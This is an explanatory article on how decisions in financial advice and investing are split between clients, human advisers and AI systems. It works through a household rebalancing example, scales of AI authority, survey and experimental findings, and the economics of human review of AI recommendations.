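# Dividing Decisions Between Humans and AI in Financial Advice and Investing

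## Financial advice, automated investing and the right to decide

Financial advice is professional help with decisions about money, such as how much to save, what to invest in and how to pay for retirement. Until about 2008 it came almost entirely from people. Software has since taken on more of the work, first building portfolios, then answering questions in everyday language and, since the spring of 2026, placing orders in ordinary customers' brokerage accounts. These services differ in which decisions they leave to the client. Decision authority is the power to settle a step such as choosing, approving or executing an investment. It may rest with the client, a human adviser, a firm or software.

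### What an adviser does

A financial adviser typically asks about the client's personal and financial circumstances, discusses goals, and then recommends a strategy, according to *Determinants of conventional and digital investment advisory decisions* (Wagner, 2024), a review of 97 publications. The client's answers form a profile that covers age, family, employment, investing experience, the need for ready cash and risk tolerance, meaning how large a loss the client can accept in pursuit of a higher return. Clients pay for advice because they lack time, fear mistakes or do not know how trading works. However, advisers can have interests of their own. A bank may direct its staff to sell particular products, and a higher commission on one fund can lead an adviser to recommend it.

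Advice in the strict sense ends with a recommendation, which the client may accept, change or ignore. Nothing in the account changes until the client agrees. In discretionary management, the client signs one agreement that sets goals and limits, and the manager then buys and sells within those limits without asking again. This is a form of delegation, which means letting another person or a system decide on one's behalf without approving each choice. Many people who call themselves financial advisers offer both arrangements, so a client can't tell from the job title alone who makes the decisions.

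### One household's portfolio

Suppose a household has a $200,000 portfolio of stock and bond funds. It has worked with an adviser to choose a target mix of 60% stock and 40% bonds, based on its risk tolerance. Stock has tended to earn more than bonds over long periods but to fall much further in bad ones. If stock lost 30% and bonds held their value, the portfolio would lose $36,000 at 60% stock and $48,000 at 80%. The household decided it could live with the smaller loss.

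Market movements then change the mix. Suppose the household began with $170,000, of which $102,000 was in stock and $68,000 in bonds. Stock rose by about 29%, to $132,000, while the bonds stayed flat. The portfolio is now worth $200,000, and 66% of it is in stock, a share nobody chose. The same 30% fall in stock would now cost the household $39,600.

Rebalancing means buying and selling to bring a portfolio back to its target mix. Sixty per cent of $200,000 is $120,000, so the household has to sell $12,000 of stock and put the money into bonds, leaving aside taxes and trading costs. The arithmetic is easy, but somebody has to notice the drift and somebody has to approve the sale, when stock has been doing well and selling it feels like a mistake.

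Investors often compare portfolios by the Sharpe ratio, which takes its name from the economist William Sharpe. It is the return above a safe rate, divided by the volatility of that return:

Sharpe ratio = (portfolio return − safe rate) ÷ volatility

Volatility here is the standard deviation of yearly returns, which measures how widely they scatter around their average. If the household's portfolio earns 7% a year on average with a volatility of 10 percentage points, and a safe government bill pays 3%, the ratio is (7 − 3) ÷ 10, or 0.4. A portfolio that earns 9% with a volatility of 20 points has a lower ratio, 0.3, because its extra return over the bill is smaller relative to its risk.

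The Sharpe ratio does not show how much risk to take. A household that moved half its money into the safe bill would halve both its extra return and its volatility, and the ratio would still be 0.4. A program can search for the portfolio with the highest ratio, but it cannot set the 60% target without learning something about the people who own the money.

### Robo-advisers and hybrid services

Robo-advisers, automated services that recommend or manage a portfolio based on a client's answers to a questionnaire about goals and risk, were the first consumer product to put software in the manager's place. ThinkAdvisor's *18 top robo advisors ranked from worst to best* (2023) dates the industry to around 2008. According to the investment research firm Morningstar (2025), the typical provider combines cheap funds that track a market index into portfolios at several levels of risk. Wagner found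 that most of the algorithms use some variant of the portfolio theory Harry Markowitz published in 1952, a method for finding the mix of investments with the highest expected return at a given volatility. Many robo-advisers also rebalance on their own, which is in effect discretionary management by software. Such a service would have sold the household's $12,000 of stock without a phone call, probably well before the drift reached six points.

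Robo-advisers held some $740 billion in the United States in early 2022, a little over 2% of the American retail market, by the Morningstar estimate that ThinkAdvisor reported. They have continued to grow since. Wealthfront, one of the best-known providers, passed $100 billion in client assets in August 2026, according to Sanders (2026), in *Wealthfront Q2 Earnings Call Highlights*, though the total includes cash accounts and so overstates how much money the software invests. Nourallah, Öhman and colleagues (2026), in their research review *Financial robo-advisors*, note that low minimums let households with little money invest. But they also find that the services use few inputs, tailor little to the individual, and fail to attract people with low financial literacy, who would probably gain the most.

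In a hybrid service, software builds or manages the portfolio and a human adviser deals with the client. Vanguard, the American fund company, used the word "hybrid" for its Personal Advisor Services, which it launched in May 2015 after a two-year pilot. Reuters' *Vanguard unveils advice and investing program for the hoi polloi* (2015) put the fee at 0.30% of assets a year, compared with 1% to 2% at many full-service firms. The example household would pay $600 a year instead of $2,000 to $4,000. More than a decade later, some large firms are still introducing hybrid services. Edward Jones (2026), an American brokerage and advice firm, opened the first part of its planned service to a small group of its own staff in August 2026 and expects a wider release in mid-2027.

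### Chatbots and trading agents

A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to write replies to requests. Chatbots built on these models reached the general public when ChatGPT was released in November 2022. InvestmentNews' *Hadrius and Greenboard raise series A funds* (2026) treats that date as the start of the rush of AI tools into the advice business. Unlike a robo-adviser, a chatbot has no fixed questionnaire or menu of portfolios. It will discuss a mortgage, a divorce or a single share, and it works with whatever the user happens to mention.

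By May 2026 more than 200 million people a month were asking ChatGPT about money, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). That month the company began letting its top-tier American subscribers connect their bank and brokerage accounts, and in June it extended the feature to a cheaper plan. The chatbot can read balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it cannot change anything in the accounts. The household could therefore ask about its 66% and get an answer that reflected its actual holdings, but it would have to make the sale itself. Few investors seem to let AI settle such matters. Diamant's *AI is changing how investors research, not who they trust* (2026) describes an HSBC survey in which 57% of affluent American investors used AI for financial tasks and 7% called it the main influence on their latest decision.

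Taha Choukhmane of the MIT Sloan School of Management and three co-authors used a simulation to test the quality of AI financial advice, as Vereckey describes in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*. They built a model of how incomes, jobs, investments and taxes change over a lifetime. They had 1,000 adults write their own requests for advice to one of three language models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, and simulated following the answers from age 22 to 89. Most of the advice was sound: to save while working, hold diversified stock funds and cut back on stock after 45.

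The chatbots handled rebalancing poorly. The simulated portfolios drifted even when the researchers replaced the users' requests with detailed ones of their own. A household that relied on these chatbots might well still be at 66%. The size of the problem today is uncertain, because the simulated investors followed the models' advice exactly and OpenAI has since released a newer generation of models.

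An AI agent can produce text and also take actions, such as placing orders. Public.com, an American brokerage, introduced trading agents for ordinary investors on 31 March 2026. AiNews' *Public.com launches AI investing agents* describes how customers state conditions and strategies, which the agents then carry out. Robinhood (2026), a much larger brokerage, followed on 27 May with a way for customers to connect outside agents to a separate account, where an agent can spend only the money the customer has put in. One of Robinhood's examples, which is close to the household's case, is an agent that analyses a portfolio, finds where it is overweight and rebalances it.

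Robinhood's first version suited people with some technical skill. At the end of September, the company gave all of its roughly 29 million customers access to ready-made agents running on OpenAI or Anthropic models (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). Customers can choose whether the agent must seek their approval before each trade. By the time of this rollout, more than 150,000 customers, about one in 200, had opened agent accounts. That was up from 70,000 in early July, when The Information found that customers were mostly using the accounts to experiment.

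Charles Schwab and JPMorgan Chase, by contrast, block outside agents that try to operate inside customers' accounts, and Citigroup and Bank of America have set similar limits (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). Schwab lets some language models connect on its own terms, and some of its clients trade through them, but the models may not move money. Professional advisers must also decide how much to let AI do in their own offices. *Agentic AI tests client trust for RIAs as Schwab urges guardrails* (Burton, November 2026) describes advisers moving from using AI for drafting to letting it act, and reports that a Schwab executive urged them to settle permissions and human review first.

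### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists have named two opposite reactions to decisions made by software. One is algorithm aversion, which means relying less on an algorithm than on a human whose advice is no better. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts, including errors, became less willing to bet on it than on a human forecaster, even when they had seen the model do better.

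Algorithm appreciation means relying more on advice said to come from an algorithm than on the same advice said to come from a person. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore coined the phrase in 2019, when they found that people estimating such things as a stranger's weight from a photograph moved their estimates further towards advice if it was labelled as coming from an algorithm.

The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. Aversion appeared in people who had seen the algorithm make mistakes, while the people who showed appreciation had mostly seen no track record. Both sets of experiments also predate ChatGPT, and their algorithms only produced a number and didn't converse with people.

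### Why the division matters in finance

Anyone who watches even a good investment algorithm for long enough will see it lose money. The household's portfolio, for example, has an average return of 7% and volatility of 10 points. If its yearly returns follow a bell curve, it will lose money in about one year out of four and earn less than the safe bill in about one year out of three.

Those odds mean that judging an adviser, human or automated, by results takes a very long time. The usual statistical test divides the average extra return by its standard error. If each year's returns are independent, that quotient equals the annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. A common threshold for ruling out luck is 2, which takes 25 years to reach at a Sharpe ratio of 0.4. A household that hands its portfolio to a new adviser or program may therefore be retired before the returns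 alone can show that the choice was good.

Single decisions are harder still to judge. Suppose the household sells its $12,000 of stock and the market then rises by 20%. The sale has cost it $2,400, less whatever the bonds earned. The decision was still right by the household's own standard, because its purpose was to limit the damage if the market fell. A client who judges advisers or software by the outcome will take authority away from a sound one after a bad year and give more to a reckless one after a good year.

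Losses fall mainly on the client. If stocks fall 30% and the 60/40 portfolio loses $36,000, an adviser who charges 1% of assets loses $360 a year in fees. Clients who use AI agents can bear an even larger share. Robinhood tells customers that they assume all risk for the orders an agent places, including orders they didn't see before the agent sent them.

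## Splitting a financial decision into steps and assigning each one

Selling $12,000 of stock to bring a portfolio back to its target involves several smaller decisions, and different people or programs can make each one. The process can be split into six steps: stating goals and facts, analysis, recommendation, approval, execution and monitoring. Kou et al., in a 2026 review of research on AI in finance, use a similar list and add learning from results. Investors can't rely much on that last step, because luck makes it hard to tell good decisions from bad ones for many years.

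For each step, it helps to write down separately who does the work and who can settle the result. The table lists both for the example household, assuming it uses a hybrid service.

| Step | In the household's case | Does the work | Settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and facts | A 60% stock target, current holdings, taxes, expenses ahead | Household and adviser | Household |
| Analysis | Stock is at 66%, which is $12,000 too much | Software | Adviser |
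| Recommendation | Sell $12,000 of stock and buy bonds | Software | Adviser |
| Approval | Yes, no or a different amount | Household | Household |
| Execution | One sale and one purchase | Software | Household, through its approval |
| Monitoring | The mix of funds, and changes in the household's life | Software for the mix, adviser for the rest | Adviser, who can start the process again |

In this arrangement the household has the final say, meaning it can accept, change or reject a recommendation before it takes effect. Under discretionary management, the manager would replace the household in the approval row, and the other rows could stay the same.

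People can easily merge approval and execution by accident. A household that lets an app place orders to save typing may find it has also handed over approval. Often no one is responsible for monitoring, since a chatbot that answers questions does not check the portfolio between them.

Sisodia (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, sorts financial work into five layers: retrieving information, transforming it, analysing it, recommending and owning the decision. Sisodia argues that AI is strongest in the lower layers and that accountability, the top layer, is the hardest to automate. British firms' use of AI is consistent with this. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 55% of firms' AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The survey predates most of today's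 AI agents.

### Whoever writes the question

The first step limits what the later steps can produce, although approval gets most of the attention. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) measured part of this effect in the simulation in which chatbots let portfolios drift. Each survey respondent described their finances to a language model and then asked it about spending and investing. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only 34% mentioned a dollar amount.

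The researchers simulated lifetimes using only prompts written by men, and again using only women's, with the same pay changes, job losses and market returns. In response to women's prompts, GPT-5.2 recommended holding 3.48 percentage points less in stocks and other risky assets, and the simulated investors had about 4% less wealth at age 60.

A gap like that could come from the prompts or from the way the model treats women. To separate the two, the researchers took the 83% of prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. A prompt by a woman could therefore carry a man's label. They then estimated

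recommended risky share = βD × (female author) + βS × (female label) + group effect + error

Each bracket equals 1 if its description is true and 0 otherwise, and the group effect accounts for differences in age, income and employment. The estimate was −0.92 points for βD, the effect of what people wrote, and −0.54 points for βS, the model's reaction to the label. Together they make a gap of 1.46 points, about two-thirds from what people wrote and one-third from the label. This split applies only to prompts that left gender out. The gap was larger among prompts that stated gender, and the experiment did not divide that part.

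Men wrote more about stocks and investment strategies, and women more about debt, bank deposits and credit unions. They may have wanted different things, so some of the difference in advice may be appropriate. The model's response to the label is harder to defend, although Choukhmane and colleagues leave open whether it reflects a stereotype or a reasonable guess about risk tolerance.

The amounts are modest for a single portfolio. On the household's $200,000, the 0.92 points from wording equal $1,840 of stock and the full 3.48 points equal $6,960, compared with a drift of $12,000. Other differences between users had effects of about the same size. Prompts from people with low financial literacy led to a recommended risky share 2.35 points lower, and prompts from people who had never asked an AI about money led to advice to save less.

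The researchers improved some of the advice by writing a detailed prompt that listed the investor's income, assets and job history, gave assumptions about returns and taxes, and asked for professional advice. With this prompt, the share of recommended saving rates that were round multiples of 10% fell from 31% to 15%, and simulated investors cut their spending less after losing a job. The prompt did not stop the drift, probably because the model's answers covered where to put new savings but not what to do with money already invested.

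The model's answers also covered matters that users had left out. Only 6% of respondents mentioned the need for ready cash, but it appeared in 83% of the answers. Follow-up questions might narrow the differences further, but the study could not test this, because the model answered each message once, in at most 200 words, with no memory of earlier exchanges. Until there is better evidence, a couple would do well to agree on a written statement of their target, holdings and coming expenses and give it to any adviser or chatbot they consult. Otherwise, whichever partner types the question influences the answer in ways the couple has not agreed to.

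### From informing to acting

Researchers describe the AI's share of a decision with scales of authority. Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues (2026), in *From Information to Delegation*, use three levels. At the "inform" level, the AI supplies facts or explanations. At "shape" it analyses or advises in a way that may influence the choice, and at "act" it carries something out. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, uses four: assist, recommend, act with approval, and act autonomously. Han's first two levels roughly match "inform" and "shape", and the other two divide "act". The household's sale looks like this at each of the four:

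| Level | What the AI does | What the household does | If the household does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assist | Reports that stock is at 66%, against a target of 60% | Works out the sale and places both orders | The portfolio keeps drifting |
| Recommend | Proposes selling $12,000 of a particular stock fund and buying bonds | Accepts, changes or rejects the proposal, then places the orders | The portfolio keeps drifting |
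| Act with approval | Prepares both orders | Confirms or cancels them | The orders wait and the portfolio keeps drifting |
| Act autonomously | Sells and buys under a standing instruction | Reads about the trade afterwards | The trade goes ahead |

The finer scale is more useful here because "act" covers both a household that keeps the final say and one that has given it up. If a busy or anxious household does nothing, it stays overexposed to stock at the first three levels, but at the fourth the sale goes ahead.

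Autonomy also changes which decision arises. Suppose the standing instruction is to rebalance whenever stock is five percentage points above target. The agent would have sold about $9,700 of stock when stock reached 65% of the portfolio, which was then worth about $194,300, so the $12,000 question would not have come up.

Bilal and colleagues also divide "act" by who chooses the transaction. A user who types "sell $12,000 of my stock fund" has already decided everything, even if the agent asks for no further confirmation. If the user types "invest my money in the best option", the agent both chooses the transaction and executes it. When judging a product, it helps to ask who chooses the transaction and whether the user has to confirm it.

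Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define levels by the human's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Mills (2026) adopts these roles in *The Mills Review*, a study for the FCA of AI in consumer finance. When the human is a consultant, the AI does most of the planning and consults the human about preferences. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from a system's capability. The same model could therefore serve the household at any of the four levels, and a better model does not by itself justify a higher level.

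A single level is still a crude description of an agent's authority. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) instead proposes a profile that covers the scope and size of the decisions, how reversible they are, how long a human takes to notice a problem, and several other features. The paper starts with the set D of all actions an agent can take. One filter, C, removes actions that are always forbidden, and a second, A, keeps those that the agent's role and the current risk allow. The agent may take only the actions in A(C(D)), and it must ask a human about any action that passes C but not A.

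The household might let an agent switch money between its two funds without approval, require approval for sales that trigger tax, and forbid transfers to outside accounts. Charles Schwab similarly bars connected AI models from moving money, and it keeps control of authentication, according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026).

### How much authority people give chatbots

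Bilal and colleagues applied their three levels to real conversations. They analysed 1.53 million prompts sent to ChatGPT and Gemini between August and October 2025 by 6,304 paid volunteers, 2,499 in the United States and 3,805 in India. They split long sessions into single-topic conversations and trained classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to find the financial ones and label what the user wanted. Half of the American users and 44% of the Indian users had at least one conversation about financial services.

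Users very rarely asked the AI to take action. "Act" requests appeared in 0.3% of the American financial conversations and 0.1% of the Indian ones, and almost all concerned budgeting and tracking. "Shape" requests appeared in 58.6% and 49.7%, and "inform" requests in 63.5% and 72.1%. Requests for the AI to choose the transaction rounded to 0.0% in both countries.

The timing explains part of this. The conversations ended five months before Public.com opened its accounts to trading agents, and there was little point then in asking a chatbot to sell a fund. Robinhood has since done the same, and Scalable Capital, a German investment platform, has begun letting customers trade through Claude and ChatGPT (Hong, 2026, *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers*). But a lack of tools is probably not the whole explanation. Only about one in 200 Robinhood customers had opened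 an agent account by the end of September 2026, though the product was then four months old.

The "act" figures are also imprecise. They represent about 60 conversations across the two countries, so a few errors would change them noticeably. Because real examples were scarce, the researchers used a language model to write most of the "act" examples for training the classifier. For requests that hand over the whole choice, 96% of the training examples were synthetic and only about 14 were real. On a test set, the classifier scored 0.71 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. That score combines all types of request, so it doesn't show how well the classifier identified "act" requests alone. The classifier may have missed real requests that were worded unlike the synthetic ones, or flagged ordinary questions as requests to act.

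The three levels also overlap. A conversation that begins with a savings account's interest rate and ends with a comparison of banks counts as both "inform" and "shape". The shares therefore add up to more than 100%, and at least a fifth of the conversations in each country must have included both levels. "Shape" is a broad category, and its largest component in the United States was solving problems such as a double charge, which has little to do with choosing investments.

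Yonder/FCA's *AI Consumer Research* (2026), a British survey of 5,026 bank customers in April 2026, found a similar order. Of the 16% who used AI for at least one personal finance task, 72% had it summarise or explain information, 61% had it suggest what to do, and 14% gave it continuing access to their data, accounts or software. The share who let AI act is presumably lower still, because giving it access does not necessarily give it permission to trade.

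Neither source measures how closely people follow the advice, which matters as much as what they ask for. A person who carries out every suggestion has given the AI more authority than the word "shape" implies. In the British survey, 14% to 25% of people who used AI while choosing a financial product said they followed its suggestion, depending on the product, and 62% to 80% said they compared the suggestion with other information. If those reports are accurate, most users still do some analysis themselves.

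### Three ways to arrange the work

In *Human–AI teams for decision-making in banking and finance*, Aksu, Morandini and Pietrantoni (2026) reviewed 13 experiments and field studies of professionals and found three ways the steps fit together in practice.

In one arrangement, the AI analyses the case and may recommend an action, but nothing happens until a human makes the final decision. The household's adviser might receive the proposed $12,000 sale, reduce it to $8,000 for tax reasons and send it on for approval. This arrangement covers both "recommend" and "act with approval".

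In another arrangement, the AI handles cases as they arrive while a human supervisor watches the results. When something looks wrong, the supervisor overrides the AI, replacing what it recommended or was about to do with a human decision. For example, an adviser with 150 client households could let software rebalance all of their portfolios and review only the unusual trades. Mills warns that such oversight weakens when reviewers have too many cases, lack the right information or trust the output too readily. Oversight can also weaken when a person who makes the final decision approves everything without reading it.

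In the third arrangement, joint iterative work, the human and the AI build the answer over several rounds. For example, the AI proposes the sale, the household mentions that it needs $15,000 for a new roof in the spring, and the AI suggests holding that sum in cash and rebalancing the rest. This arrangement has no single position on the scales of authority because both sides change the analysis and the recommendation. Someone still has to approve the final version, and it is easy to forget who when both sides have contributed.

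The AI made the first analysis in all 13 studies, so they provide little evidence about the reverse order, in which a person forms a view and the AI then checks it.

### Deciding which steps to hand over

Most proposals for assigning authority rely on consequence, reversibility and ease of checking. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, includes all three in a longer list of task characteristics. It also lists subjectivity, meaning how far success depends on preference rather than fact, and argues that highly subjective tasks need a human to specify what counts as good. Setting the 60% target is such a task, because no calculation can show that a household ought to tolerate a $36,000 loss.

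Sisodia combines the criteria in a grid. If a mistake would be serious and hard to undo, and nobody can check the work independently, humans should make the decision and use AI mainly for preparation. If strong checks exist, AI may recommend or prepare a serious action, but a person approves it. Minor, reversible actions can run automatically if strong checks exist, and otherwise a person reviews them first. Mills expects consumer finance to develop in much the same way, with more automation of routine, easily reversed tasks.

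Getting the household's sale wrong does limited damage. If nobody makes the sale and stocks then fall 30%, the household loses $3,600 more than it planned for. If someone mistakenly sets the target at 80%, the same fall costs an extra $12,000. This is a reason to guard the target more closely than the individual trades.

Reversibility is less clear. Tomašev and colleagues list executing a financial trade as an irreversible action, alongside deleting a database. A household can't recall a completed sale, but it can buy the fund back, and the price difference tends to grow with the delay. If a stock fund has a yearly volatility of 16%, its price typically moves by about 1% in a day and 8% in a quarter, so undoing a mistaken $12,000 sale might cost or gain the household about $120 the next day and $960 if it notices only on its quarterly statement. Tax can make the sale harder to undo. If the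 household paid $8,000 for the fund, it owes $600 on its $4,000 gain at a 15% rate, even if it buys everything back. In an American retirement account, the sale would trigger no tax.

Checking the trade in advance takes simple arithmetic, provided that the agent follows a fixed rule. Checking it a year later can be harder. Han defines a "verifiability gap" as

gap = max(0, verification required − verification available)

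The first quantity grows with the AI's authority, and the second depends on the firm's records. In one of Han's experiments on credit applications, a routine model update moved an applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the approval threshold, and an auditor with only the new model could not reproduce the original refusal. An auditor can reconstruct a sale that followed the five-point rule from a record of the rule, the holdings and the prices, but if an agent sold because the market "looked weak", the decision might be impossible to reconstruct after the model changes.

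By these criteria, the household could reasonably let software rebalance its retirement account without approval but require approval in a taxable one. Sisodia is more cautious and lists trading among the activities that firms should automate later, but that advice concerns financial institutions in general, not a household moving money between two broad funds.

A crash is a harder test. Suppose the household has rebalanced and holds $120,000 of stock and $80,000 of bonds. Stock falls by 30%, to $84,000, and in the same month one partner loses their job. The portfolio is worth $164,000, and the rule now requires moving $14,400 from bonds into stock. The household spends $5,000 a month, so the transfer equals almost three months of living expenses.

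The calculation is as easy to check as before, but the facts behind the target have changed, and the software may not have the new information. If stocks fall another 20%, the $14,400 purchase will be worth $11,520 just when the household may need the money. The consequence and reversibility of the purchase are both reasons to ask the household first. However, the household may have delegated rebalancing because it expected to panic in a crash and refuse to buy. If it still has enough cash and its goals are the same, asking for approval could lead it to make the mistake the rule was meant to prevent.

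One way out is for the agent to ask the household, before a large purchase of stock, whether its income, expenses or plans have changed, rather than whether now is a good time to buy. If something has changed, the process returns to the first step and the adviser reviews the target. Otherwise, the standing instruction applies. The household keeps its say on matters only it knows about, and the purchase waits perhaps a day for the reply. A frightened household could still answer yes just to stop the trade, but it would then have to explain to its adviser what had changed.

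## Testing whether a person and an AI decide better together

A firm can add a human check to an automated process by asking the household before a large stock purchase, or by having an adviser review every trade the software proposes. Either check can catch mistakes or introduce them, and the firm has to run a test to learn which happens more often.

### Comparing human, AI and both

The test compares the decisions of a human alone, the AI alone, and a human with the AI on the same cases. Suppose an advice firm has 1,000 old client files. It removes any information from after the original decision and runs the AI on every file. It then gives each file to two randomly chosen advisers, one who works without the AI and one who sees its recommendation. No adviser should get the same file twice, because remembering the first answer would distort the comparison. The people who score the answers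 should not know where they came from.

Many experiments leave out the AI alone, although it is the cheapest of the three to run. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that shows why it matters. People did several tasks with and without an AI's predictions, and these were the shares of correct answers in two of them:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI |
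|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, adding people made the AI's results four points worse, so a company would have done better to use the AI alone. On the bird images, people and the AI together did better than either alone. A company that compared only the first and last columns would miss this difference and think both projects had succeeded. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust the AI, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

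Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work. An adviser who remembers catching a bad trade may not know about the good trades that other advisers stopped.

### Three measures and their gaps

Researchers often measure reliance, meaning how far a person's decision follows the AI's advice, by the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

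Suppose the adviser thinks the household should keep $20,000 in cash. The software recommends $10,000, and the adviser settles on $15,000. The weight on advice is (15,000 − 20,000) ÷ (10,000 − 20,000), or 0.5. Ignoring the software would give 0 and adopting its figure would give 1.

The measure does not show whether the advice was any good. It is also undefined when the first answer equals the advice, and erratic when the two are close. If the adviser had started at $10,100 and ended at $10,500, the weight would be −4. An average of 0.5 could mean that everyone went halfway, or that half the people adopted the advice and the other half ignored it. The formula also requires the person's answer from before they saw the advice, which clients rarely write down. Pass-through, the share of a difference between two randomly assigned recommendations that appears in final choices, does not require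 this initial answer.

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. It takes two numbers to describe: the share of wrong recommendations a person rejects, *s*, and the share of right ones the person rejects, *r*. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and rejecting a wrong recommendation always leads to the right answer, then

accuracy together = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)s

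This is higher than the AI's own accuracy only if (1 − a)s is greater than ar, which is much harder to achieve when the AI is more accurate. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the reviewer has to reject wrong recommendations at more than four times the rate of right ones. If it is right 95% of the time, the ratio has to be more than 19, so a reviewer who rejects 5% of the right recommendations would have to reject over 95% of the wrong ones.

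These rates give every mistake the same weight, and they can be calculated only when the right answer is known. A question such as how much cash a family should hold may have several reasonable answers.

Complementarity is the case in which human and AI together do better than either does alone. In terms of average error, it requires

error together < the smaller of (human's error, AI's error)

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity as a yes-or-no property of one way of working, on one task and one set of cases. Complementarity allows for an answer that neither side proposed at the start, whereas reliance is only about moving towards the AI's answer. The household's discussion with the chatbot produced such an answer, which was to hold the roof money in cash and rebalance the rest.

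A yes-or-no result doesn't show how large the gain was, what it required or which errors remain. It also doesn't cover arrangements nobody tested. An adviser and an AI might pass the test when they work on every account together, but do worse than if the AI handled the retirement accounts and the adviser handled the taxable ones. Failing the test does not always mean the human should be removed. Where law or safety rules out full automation, Vaccaro and colleagues consider it reasonable to ask only whether the AI improves on the human alone.

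### Scoring a decision without waiting for the return

All these comparisons need a score for each decision. A firm can base the score on what was knowable at the time, looking at expected return, risk, fit with the client's goals, and whether another available option was better in some respect and worse in none. The actual return is a poor score because luck can make a sound sale look like a mistake.

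Expected return is the average return implied by a set of assumptions. Suppose the firm assumes that stock will earn 9% a year and bonds 4%. The household's portfolio then has an expected return of 7% at its target of 60% stock and 7.3% at 66%. Not rebalancing raises the expected return by $600 a year, but it also adds $3,600 to the loss if stock falls 30%. Selling $12,000 of stock is the right answer for this client because the household decided to hold 60%, not because of either figure. The firm should set its assumptions before it sees any answers, and it should not take them from the AI it is testing.

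A choice is dominated if another available option is at least as good in every respect and better in one. For example, if two funds track the same index with the same tax treatment and service, but one charges 0.05% a year and the other 0.50%, the Second fund is dominated. On $120,000 of stock, it costs an extra $540 a year. Choosing it is clearly a mistake, even without a forecast or a theory of risk tolerance. But many bad portfolios contain no dominated choices, so an AI that avoids dominated choices may still give poor advice.

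Laboratory experiments can avoid the problem by inventing a market in which the researcher knows the odds. The researcher can then score decisions unambiguously, but the experiment is somewhat less realistic.

### When human review pays for itself

Test results allow a firm to work out whether human review is worth its cost. Suppose reviewers check *N* recommendations at a cost of *c* each and override *n* of them. In all the other cases the AI's recommendation takes effect exactly as it would have without review, so these cases add only the cost of checking. A share *q* of the overrides corrects an error by the AI, with an average gain of *G*. The rest spoil a right answer, with an average loss of *L*. The value of review is therefore

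net value = n[qG − (1 − q)L] − Nc

and review pays if n[qG − (1 − q)L] > Nc.

Suppose the AI is right in 80% of 1,000 cases. Reviewers override 100 recommendations, and 40% of the overrides correct an error. Correcting an error gains $900, changing a right answer to a wrong one loses $300, and each check costs $10.

| | Cases | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 40 | +$36,000 |
| Right answers spoiled | 60 | −$18,000 |
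| Checks | 1,000 | −$10,000 |
| Net value | | +$8,000 |

Right answers fall from 800 to 780, so accuracy drops from 80% to 78%. The firm still comes out $8,000 ahead, if it counts its clients' gains and losses as its own, because the mistakes the reviewers fix cost more than the greater number they make. A $900 error might be an unnecessary sale that triggers a 15% tax on a $6,000 gain, while a $300 error might leave a portfolio slightly off target for a few months.

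Solving the rule for *q* gives the break-even point:

q > (L + Nc/n) ÷ (G + L)

In the example, this is 400 ÷ 1,200, or one-third. Accuracy improves only if more than half of the overrides are right. If the share is between a third and a half, review makes the advice less accurate but still makes the firm money. This depends entirely on the difference between *G* and *L*. If a correction were also worth $300, the same reviewers would lose the firm $16,000.

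Estimating these numbers takes a fair amount of data. With 100 overrides, the standard error of *q* is about 0.05, so a measured 40% is too close to one-third for the firm to be confident of a profit. Accuracy is easier to compare when the firm tests each arrangement on the same cases. The human and the AI differ on only 100 cases here, and a 60–40 split among them is 2 standard errors from an even split. If the firm had compared two separate sets of 1,000 cases, the same two-point drop in accuracy would have been only about 1.1 standard errors from zero.

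A firm may do better by reviewing fewer cases. Suppose software flags 400 unusual recommendations, including 80 of the 100 that reviewers would have overridden, and the overrides have the same 40% success rate. The overrides are then worth $14,400 and the checks cost $4,000, for a net gain of $10,400.

The result can also change when a firm replaces its AI model. In the example, reviewers correct 20% of the AI's errors and change 7.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. If a new model is right 95% of the time and the reviewers keep the same habits, they will correct 10 errors and make about 71 right answers wrong. Review then loses about $22,000. The reviewers might adjust to the better model, but the firm can't assume they will, so it needs to run the test again.

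### What two meta-analyses found

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare tasks scored in different ways, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, human or AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

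The average combines opposite results. When the human was better alone, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better alone, adding a human lowered performance by 0.54. The human made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, so the analysis mostly describes that arrangement. Most of the tasks were choices from a fixed list, such as "fake" or "genuine". In the few experiments where people created something, the combination had a small advantage that could have been due to chance. An adviser who picks a fund is choosing from a list, while one who writes a retirement plan is doing something closer to creating.

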